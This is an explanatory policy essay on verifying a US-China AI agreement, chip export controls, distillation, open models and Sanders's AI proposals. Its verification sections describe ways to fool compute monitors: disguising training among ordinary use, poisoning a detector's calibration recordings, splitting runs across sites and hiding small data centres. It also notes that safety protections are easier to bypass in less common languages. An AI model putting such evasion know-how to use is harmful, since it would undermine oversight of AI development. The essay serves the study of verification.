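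The layers that rely on people need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models, so a secret project of that size would have many possible informants. Baker and colleagues suggest regular meetings between employees and inspectors, which would make it harder to tell who had talked. A Chinese engineer would still need courage to report a state project to Americans. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know about a project.

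### Inspectors in place of technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), found that most verification methods needed years of research. But it argues that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access.

A future chip, for example, might confirm its location by measuring how quickly it exchanges messages with servers around the world. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key the chip uses to identify itself. Inspectors could start sooner by visiting each declared data centre, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed.

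They could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections within each group but very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text for users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to anyone's code.

Giving inspectors physical access is the most practical way to begin if both governments really want an agreement, as Scher and Thiergart assume, but it is also the most intrusive. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors continuous physical access at first and later replaces some of their visits with tamper-resistant chips. Baker and colleagues focus more on methods that keep outsiders away from sensitive material, but those methods are not ready.

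### Prototypes and pilots

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concluded that on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training did not yet exist at the standard that governance would require. The best experimental results since then have come from measuring electric current.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, serving users and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for unfamiliar models. They then tried to disguise training in four ways. The most successful disguise mixed small model updates with ordinary use. A detector prepared for the other three disguises caught this one 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. That rose to at least 98% when the detector also checked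 for the brief dip in power during a model update. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would hinder even a developer who escaped detection.

Their method needs examples of forbidden work, but Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only permitted work and raised an alarm at anything different. This method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce more than 100 false alarms an hour, far too many for people to investigate.

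Kimpson also found a way to defeat the detector. The alarm threshold was based on 340 short recordings of permitted work. Adding 18 recordings of training, a minute and a half in total, made the detector miss one form of hidden training, and it gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to closely supervise the recordings used to set the threshold. Kimpson used a very small model, and both experiments involved a single chip, so neither shows that the method works in a large data centre.

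Two companies are building larger systems. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is working on a pilot that combines network taps with rerunning declared work on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The start-up Lucid is fitting monitoring equipment to 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* allows 18 months for the project. The institute's team will attack the system without showing Lucid its plan, and the results will be public even if they are bad.

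Lucid says that this will not be good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. One of its targets is to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10%. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 10% error could hide about 10^25 FLOP a month, enough for a whole training run at the Sanders-Casar threshold. Power estimates would have to become much more accurate or be combined with other checks.

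Cost and time estimates are scarce. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for such devices in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. At most, that totals $14.1 million, enough to buy only about 470 H100 chips. More money may follow, since leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

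### Cases that inspectors could miss

Inspectors can put meters only on data centres they know about. Satellites are good at finding large ones, mainly because the cooling equipment is visible. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. From above, the cooling units of the 1,000-chip site in the example would look much like those of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 chips would fit in a shipping container. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a determined government could hide a site of that size.

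*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal a data centre on the seabed. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build one, so employees might reveal the project even if satellites didn't detect it. For most hidden sites, following chips from the factory is more promising than looking for buildings. But this would miss chips already in circulation, including those smuggled into China. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 chips there in 2024 and 2025.

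A developer could also split a training run among several sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days, but each site's records would show only a tenth of that. To detect the full run, inspectors would have to combine records from different owners and perhaps different countries. Slow connections between sites would make such a run harder, but researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Scher and Thiergart concluded that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

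As the compute needed for a given ability falls, the inspections become weaker, as do the limits. If the need falls threefold each year, work that takes 1,000 chips a month to complete will take only about 12 chips the same time after four years, few enough to own without inspection under the draft treaty. A country can also get more from an existing model, without training it again, by letting it compute for longer on each problem. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced AI so that governments can prepare defences before a particular ability spreads, though they do not think it can hold that ability back forever.

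Military facilities pose a more political problem, since neither government will want its rival's sensors there. Exempting them would be easy to negotiate, but even 1,000 exempt chips could complete a training run at the draft treaty's limit every month. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, a run would take them nearly ten months. Negotiators could therefore allow each side a fixed number of unmonitored chips, small enough to suit the chosen limit. Inspectors could count the chips entering a site without seeing what happens inside. This arrangement would be harder where the same cluster serves both an army and ordinary customers.

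Inspectors could verify little about models already on the internet. They cannot find every copy, and two H100 chips have enough memory to hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision. An agreement could still cover large-scale further training or use of such models. If a model has not yet been released, inspectors could check that its developer keeps the parameters inside a guarded data centre, but the developer would have to give up open publication.

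### What inspectors would learn besides compliance

The inspectors' government might use what they see to help its companies or plan an attack. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives examples of what apparently harmless records could reveal. The timing of declared jobs could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis. Data that seem safe to share today may reveal more when a better AI analyses them in five years.

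Daley worries that the fear of spying could reinforce itself. A government that fears spying shares less, so its rival is less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because the same tools that can find a forbidden training run can also reveal secrets.

Some designs would let inspectors check records without collecting them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes one in which the operator keeps the records and gives the inspectors only signed hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It does not reveal the file's contents, but it would no longer match if the file were changed, so the operator cannot alter the records later without being detected. The inspectors pick some records at random,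 and the operator enters them into a secure system. Computers supplied by each side repeat the work and compare results, and the system releases only an answer they agree on.

A modest number of random checks can be enough. If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspectors check n of them, their chance of finding at least one false record is approximately:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the records are false, 20 checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one false record, and 60 checks have a 95% chance. This assumes that checking a false record always exposes it and that the operator has not left the forbidden work out of the records. Network taps are meant to catch such omissions.

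The two sides also have to trust the equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest a shared computing centre in which the inspectors guard the machines while the inspected country controls everything that leaves the room. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a cluster's network traffic without relying on a processor that both sides must trust. These designs could greatly reduce what inspectors learn, though nobody has shown that they would withstand an attack by a major intelligence service. They also don't limit what such a service can find out by other means.

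### Lessons from nuclear inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over the same trade-off before they left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, while Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from the science.

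The 1987 missile treaty shows how much inspection two rivals can accept when they want an agreement. American and Soviet inspectors confirmed the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles, and each side kept a team outside one of the other's missile factories for years. Missiles suited such inspection because they are large, easy to count and of little use for anything else.

The work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is closer to AI verification, because it inspects an industry with many peaceful uses. It keeps accounts of uranium and plutonium, seals containers and installs cameras, and host countries escort its inspectors. These methods worked much better for declared material than for secret programmes. Iraq was working on a bomb while the agency inspected its declared sites, and inspectors discovered the full extent of the work only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then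 gained broader powers in countries that agreed to them. According to Baker and colleagues, it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. It depends on governments to punish violations. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

Chips are harder to verify than fissile material in several ways. Plutonium gives off radiation that identifies it, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers. A country can also copy a finished model to another site in hours without moving any chips, which it cannot do with plutonium. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, while the computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Two features of advanced chips help inspectors. Very few factories make them, and they become outdated within years, so a secret stockpile gradually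 loses value compared with new chips, while plutonium remains usable for many decades.

An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods of checking compliance that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants a similar effort for AI, but in much shorter cycles and perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

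Chinese and Western researchers have begun comparing approaches to verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) discusses verification through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and calls for research that both countries can trust. A joint test of verification equipment could start with a few dozen ordinary chips and an open-weight model, so that neither side would have to reveal secrets to find out whether the equipment works.

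## Chip controls, model copying and distrust

The chips that inspectors would count are also at the centre of the longest-running dispute between Washington and Beijing over AI. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to stop China from getting enough of them to match American models. Disputes over copied models, hacking and supply chains have followed, and all of them affect what the two governments will tell each other about safety.

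### How the chip controls work

A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, to sell an advanced AI chip to a Chinese customer. Many foreign manufacturers that rely on American technology also need a licence. The first rules blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling China their high-end AI chips, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Biden administration tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024.

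Donald Trump then loosened the chip controls. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip one tier below its best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect the next month. Officials now decide on such sales case by case instead of refusing them by default. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, including that a seller may export at most half as much computing power as it ships to American customers. After the Shenzhen summit in November, Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip that China could buy.

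But a Chinese company could train a model without importing chips by renting them in Malaysia over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting a "path of least resistance" around the controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close that path with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Owners of existing chips need one before they start renting to such companies on that scale.

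The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 760 of them would take 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and just over a year to reach 10^25. A data centre within the limit can therefore run models and train modest ones, but it cannot train a new frontier model in a reasonable time. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts connected data centres together, so splitting the job among them would not help. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

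The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials think the risk of diversion is high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file reports. The rule controls chips that leave the United States, so it does not appear to cover data centres inside the country. A bill to extend the export controls to remote access has passed the House but not the Senate.

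Washington's stated reason for the rule is that China could use rented chips to train models that help it develop weapons, spy on computer networks or spread disinformation. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed. It threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked for a return to consultation. Neither ministry threatened to end the AI dialogue.

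Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes the Commerce Department as saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

### Smuggling

Chinese buyers who cannot get a licence have used intermediaries since the controls began. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the voice-recognition company iFlytek rented Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. Smugglers also ship physical chips to China, perhaps hundreds of thousands of them.

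The largest known case under investigation involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That would buy 400,000 chips at $30,000 each, but nobody has established how many, if any, reached China. Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia is investigating whether any were then sent elsewhere.

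Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Bessent complained in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. If he did hold back for that reason, a wish for good relations weakened enforcement, which is what opponents of cooperation fear.

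### Whether the controls work

The controls probably slow Chinese AI but speed up Chinese chipmaking. The smuggling is evidence that they slow AI, since companies would not go to such trouble for chips they could do without. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Institute for Security and Technology expects H200 sales to help China build better frontier models, which implies that the earlier ban was holding China back.

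Nobody can measure how much the chip controls have affected Chinese AI, because nobody can observe how it would have developed without them. American companies also spend far more, which would have given them a lead anyway.

The controls have been weakest where they relied on a technical threshold. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that American officials underestimated how much Chinese developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. The officials also put too much weight on how fast chips exchange data, although a manufacturer could understate that speed or let buyers adjust it after the sale. Chinese developers have also reduced the computing power they need, partly with designs like DeepSeek-V3's.

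China's own chips have improved too. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process, well past the 14-to-16-nanometre limit that the controls were meant to enforce. Beijing had been subsidising chipmakers since long before the controls began in 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy local chips even though they were worse than Nvidia's.

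Few Chinese companies have ordered the H200, even though they can now apply for it. Bessent told CNBC that China was trying to build its own range of chips and was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne. He has an interest in saying so, but the shortage of orders supports his account. If he is right, Beijing is accepting slower progress in AI now so that Washington cannot cut off its chip supply later.

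That choice would also make an agreement harder to check. Foreign inspectors could enter each new Chinese chip factory only with Beijing's permission.

### Distillation

Copying a model's abilities is harder to police than moving chips, because it requires only a user account. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies often do this to make smaller versions of their own models. It is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

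On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The US government regards distillation as theft and as a way around the chip controls, since a company that learns from another's model needs less computing power to catch up. Asia Times reports that DeepSeek and others turned to distillation as the controls tightened, so the controls may have encouraged it.

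Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). In October the commerce ministry said Chinese companies had progressed through basic research and sustained investment. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

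In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, that would be 16 billion tokens, or about a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. But developers can use such answers late in training to teach reasoning or programming, where a small amount of good material has a large effect. Distillation better explains why a Chinese model can quickly match an American one at a particular skill than why some Chinese models are cheap to run. Their low running costs come partly from their design, which developers can't copy from another model's answers.

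The dispute over model copying gives American companies a reason to refuse Chinese researchers the access that a shared safety test would need. A cap on the number of questions could help, since a test for dangerous knowledge might use a few thousand, far fewer than the millions that Anthropic complained of.

### Hacking and espionage

Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous", said that attackers are using them, and argued that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Attackers use American models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

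In October 2026 the United States ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies. It had recently sanctioned Chinese companies for alleged theft of trade secrets. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". In the same statement, the ministry asked the United States to "make good use" of the AI dialogue.

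American sceptics can cite a 2015 agreement in which Xi and Barack Obama promised that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking. The thefts seemed to decline for a while, but by 2018 American officials were saying China had broken the promise. The agreement included talks between ministers but no independent way to establish who was behind an attack. An AI agreement that relied on each side's word about its own models would have the same defect.

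Espionage also limits what the two sides can exchange. An expert who explains how to test a model for hacking ability may reveal which weaknesses his own government exploits.

### Models that nobody can recall

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a safety test has to come before release, and a mistake in the test can't be undone. Users can also retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, often at little cost.

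China has strong reasons not to restrict open models. Open models have won Chinese companies users around the world, and foreign users run them on their own chips, which helps companies that are short of chips. Chinese officials also present open models as a way to share AI with poorer countries. Washington is in a weak position to object, because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models too. The November chip rule also removed the Biden administration's export classification for model weights, though that classification had never covered published models.

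A ban on open models would therefore face opposition in both countries. A delay would be easier to accept. A developer could offer a powerful new model only through its own servers for, say, six months, watch how people misused it, and publish the weights if it found nothing serious. The developer would lose some users and would not discover every danger, but it would find some problems in time to correct them before publishing the weights. However, a rival could use distillation to copy much of the model's ability during those months and publish its own version first.

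### The supply-chain accord

The day before the chip rule came out, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, the Pax Silica group's agreement to protect the supply chains behind AI. Early reports, such as EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), counted nine governments, but the State Department lists ten: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

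Guancha, a Chinese news site, reports in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) that the US and other signatories of a declaration on AI supply chain security broadly defined what they want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" include software, know-how and raw materials, and "critical infrastructure" includes ports, power systems and digital platforms. Five working groups will discuss how to cooperate. The declaration has no common list of controlled goods and no binding restriction on exports to China.

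The United States aims to depend less on China, which dominates the processing of rare earths and other minerals. China's foreign ministry replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form closed circles. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of politicising the supply chain.

The declaration changes little by itself, but its membership could matter to a safety agreement. Japan and South Korea supply essential chipmaking materials and memory, so a group that coordinates supply could later help to track chips. But China, which is not a member, would have to trust that group. Even members may have doubts. Singapore signed the declaration and appeared the next day on the American list of countries likely to let chips through to China. Guancha also reports that some EU governments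 worry that American rules could limit their freedom to regulate technology, although Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign.

### Does cooperation help Beijing?

One objection to safety talks is that American experts would give away useful knowledge. Whether they would depends on the subject of the research. The official dialogue does not appear to have tested this claim, since there is no public sign that specialists have exchanged any technical details.

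The other claim is that Beijing will offer to discuss the dangers of AI if Washington relaxes its export controls. China did ask for looser controls in Geneva in 2024. Before the September talks, the Chinese columnist Chen Xia wrote that what Beijing "truly cares about" is access to technology and easier export controls. He expected the United States to concede neither, and the talks to produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". The link with the trade talks makes such a bargain easier to arrange.

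Since the dialogue began, however, the United States has tightened its chip controls, and China has received no public concession on them in return for safety talks. The H200 decision came months before the dialogue began. Lutnick's alleged delay over Megaspeed is better evidence for the critics, but according to Trump the concern was the overall relationship with China, which includes a trade truce. Ending the safety talks would not have removed that concern.

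The critics are right that the risk would grow if the talks became valuable. A president who wanted to announce an agreement before an election might allow more chip exports in exchange for one. Congress could reduce that temptation by passing the Senate proposals to let it review export licences for advanced chips.

### Do the controls destroy trust?

The opposite argument is that no government will accept limits on AI from a rival that is trying to keep it behind. Beijing would see a cap on training compute as another form of export control, especially while American companies had more chips and better models. Chen accuses Washington of using safety talks to write global rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage. The controls can also lead to retaliation. After the December 2024 rules, China restricted exports of critical minerals to American military users, according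 to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024).

The record so far does not show that China has called off talks after any new chip restriction. It would be expected to have done so at least once if the controls made talks impossible.

| American restriction | China's response | Official contact on AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023: tighter chip controls | Protest | Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks the next month; officials met in May 2024 |
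| December 2024: further chip controls | Limits on mineral exports | None in the seven weeks before Biden left office |
| September 2026: accusation of distillation | Defence of the practice | Officials met 12 days later |
| October 2026: federal ban on Chinese AI | Protest, and a request to use the AI dialogue | Trump and Xi discussed AI in November |
| November 2026: limits on renting chips | Threat of countermeasures | Trump and Xi discussed AI three days later |

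In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, but a month later it agreed to a second round of talks on AI. Beijing seems to regard the AI talks as useful to itself rather than as a favour to withdraw when it objects to American actions.

Even if talks continue, they may achieve little. There is no public record of the technical exchange promised for November, and the new chip rule could be one reason, though neither government has said so. Continuing to talk under pressure is also much easier than admitting inspectors. The controls may therefore do harm only at the inspection stage, when China would have to show a rival how many chips it has and where they are.

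### Trading chips for inspections

The United States could offer to relax its chip controls in exchange for commitments it can check. China might, for example, receive more or better chips if it put them in declared data centres and let inspectors confirm how they were used. This would give Beijing a reason to accept monitoring and put the new chips under a system both sides understood.

Both governments have already bargained over export controls. In late 2025 the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new limits on rare earths. But when Trump allowed the H200 sales, he asked for a 25% share of the revenue but did not ask China for any commitment on AI safety. Washington would now have to offer something better, and selling a stronger chip would reduce its lead further. The offer also loses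 value as China's own chips improve, so an American government that wants to trade the controls for inspections has a reason to do it soon.

Even if the chip controls are not relaxed, the records they require could form part of a register of who controls large amounts of computing power. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their users, and sellers of the H200 must list remote users in China and certain other countries. A Senate proposal would also have the Commerce Department track AI chips. These records would leave out Chinese-made chips and depend on honest declarations.

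China is unlikely to accept a tracking system that the United States designs alone. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed location tracking for exported chips, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor". Nvidia denied it. China would be more likely to accept a tracking device if Chinese engineers could take it apart first and American data centres had to install it too.

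## What would keep AI working for ordinary people

A treaty that capped training runs and let inspectors into data centres could still leave most people poorer, more closely watched and without a say over the companies that build AI. Sanders wants more than such a treaty, and told reporters in June 2026 that "the goal here is to make AI work for ordinary people" (Munis, 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*).

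In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, Sanders calls for a shorter working week with no loss of pay, guaranteed housing, health care and education, safeguards for children, protection for privacy and elections, and international action to keep AI under human control. All but the last of these proposals are for Americans. People in poorer countries would also need access to the technology, and people everywhere need someone other than its owners to be able to block decisions about how it is used.

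| Requirement | What outsiders could check | Can one country secure it alone? | Where the rule belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from catastrophe | Whether a developer stops when its model fails an independent safety test | No, a model built elsewhere can do the same damage | A binding agreement that each country enforces at home |
| Work and income | Notice before AI layoffs, and what displaced workers earn a year later | Mostly | Domestic law, above an international minimum |
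| A share of the gains | How much of AI companies' profit reaches the public | Only from companies it can tax | Domestic law for its own companies, tax treaties for foreign ones |
| Protection from surveillance and manipulation | Whether police need a warrant and courts hear complaints | Yes at home, but not against foreign governments | Domestic law, with an international rule on exports |
| Access for poorer countries | A model's price relative to local wages, and its test results in local languages | No, most countries depend on foreign suppliers | An agreement with money attached |
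| Public control over developers | Whether a body that answers to voters can stop a release | Only for companies within its reach | Domestic law, including competition law |

Much of this therefore doesn't require a treaty. Congress can protect Americans' privacy and support people who lose their jobs without China's agreement.

Protecting people from an AI catastrophe requires an agreement between the US, China and Europe, and the safety tests it relies on would have to cover languages other than English. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI found users can bypass safety protections more easily in some less common languages. A model could pass every test in English and still help with a dangerous request made in another language.

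### Surveillance and manipulation

Surveillance is the problem governments can do most about on their own, because the police and employers they need to restrain are usually in their own country. The EU's AI Act already bans mass scraping of photographs for facial recognition and most software that infers workers' emotions. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. In China the state does much of the surveillance itself, and a treaty is unlikely to change that.

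The AI Act does not stop a European company from selling a system abroad that it could not sell at home. An international rule could require each country to forbid such exports. Governments could also promise not to use AI to manipulate each other's elections, though investigators often struggle to prove who ran a campaign of fake accounts.

### Jobs and labour standards

Sanders warns in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* that AI, automation and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. His staff produced that figure by asking ChatGPT to judge how much of each occupation machines could do, so it is closer to a guess than a forecast.

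The evidence from 2026 shows harm to some groups but no mass unemployment. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that technology companies had laid off more than 142,000 people that year by early June, and that several named AI investment as the reason. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20% from its 2024 peak. Some of the layoffs would have happened anyway, and blaming AI can make a struggling company look modern. Fortune reported in December that companies across the economy had attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. American employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month, and unemployment was 4.0% in November.

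The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, writes labour treaties that bind the countries that ratify them. Its 1982 convention on dismissals already requires employers planning layoffs for technological reasons to inform workers' representatives in good time, consult them on ways to avoid or soften the layoffs, and notify the authorities. About three dozen countries have ratified it, including France and Spain, but the United States, China, Germany and Britain have not.

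An AI labour standard could build on that convention by requiring employers to report how many jobs they cut because of AI and requiring governments to support the people affected for a set period. New York State already asks employers who give notice of a mass layoff whether automation was a cause. The ILO's work on a convention for platform workers covers software that assigns jobs, sets pay and suspends accounts.

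Neither the United States nor China has ratified the ILO's two basic conventions on free trade unions and collective bargaining, so a new convention might not bind either of them. Domestic law will matter more. Congress set the American 40-hour week in a 1938 law, without a treaty, and could shorten it the same way. An international minimum standard would help most where employers can move work to the country with the weakest rules. It could also cover the people who prepare data for AI, such as the Kenyans who earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI.

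*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) notes that AI could also take away poorer countries' advantage in labour-intensive work. If an American model replaces a call centre in Manila, the profit goes to California, and the Philippine government has to support the people who lost their jobs.

### The sovereign wealth fund

Sanders wants the public to own half of the AI industry. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a US Senate bill from June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. It covers AI data centres, the hardware in them, models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and advanced robotics. Companies that also have other businesses would have 90 days to separate their AI business.

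The companies would pay in newly issued shares. If a company has E shares and issues N new ones to the government, the government's stake is:

N ÷ (E + N) = 1/2, so N = E

A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued shares, the fund would receive an equal number.

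A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on each company's board. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, subject to Senate approval, and no more than four could belong to one party. Shareholders could not sue the fund's directors for putting public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. Sanders said in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that this representation matters more than the payments. With half the votes, the fund could block a decision but would need another shareholder's support to force one.

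The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year. With about 340 million Americans, that gives:

5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 340 million ≈ $1,030 each

Congress would have to vote for each payment, and the bill does not require the fund to sell shares. Without sales, the fund would depend on dividends, and Munis points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. If the companies paid out 0.5% of their share value each year, the fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 per American. It could press the companies for bigger dividends or sell some shares, but selling would reduce the public's control. Sanders told reporters that Americans could not lose money on shares they had not bought. That is true, but shares that pay no dividend would not provide them with an income.

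The estimate also assumes that investors would still value the companies as highly after the government took half the votes.

### Objections to the fund

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from oil that the public already owned, according to Gioino. Sanders replies that AI companies also used a public resource when they trained their models on books, code, art and conversations. Cato's other objection, that a government with a financial stake in companies can't regulate them neutrally, is harder to answer. Sanders's other bill would ban superintelligence, which would probably reduce the value of the fund's shares and the payments that voters had come to expect. The fund would therefore give the government a reason to keep the companies growing, which conflicts with the purpose of the ban.

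The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, worries that government directors pursuing the same goals on the boards of rival companies would weaken competition, and that companies would use these directors to win contracts or keep out newcomers. The bill bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), whose headline wrongly describes a yearly payment as monthly, objects to the new regulatory regime that would come with the tax.

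Analysts quoted by Columbia Gorge News predicted that companies would move abroad. The bill would make that difficult by treating many that moved as American for tax purposes, but it could not stop founders from starting their next company in London or Singapore.

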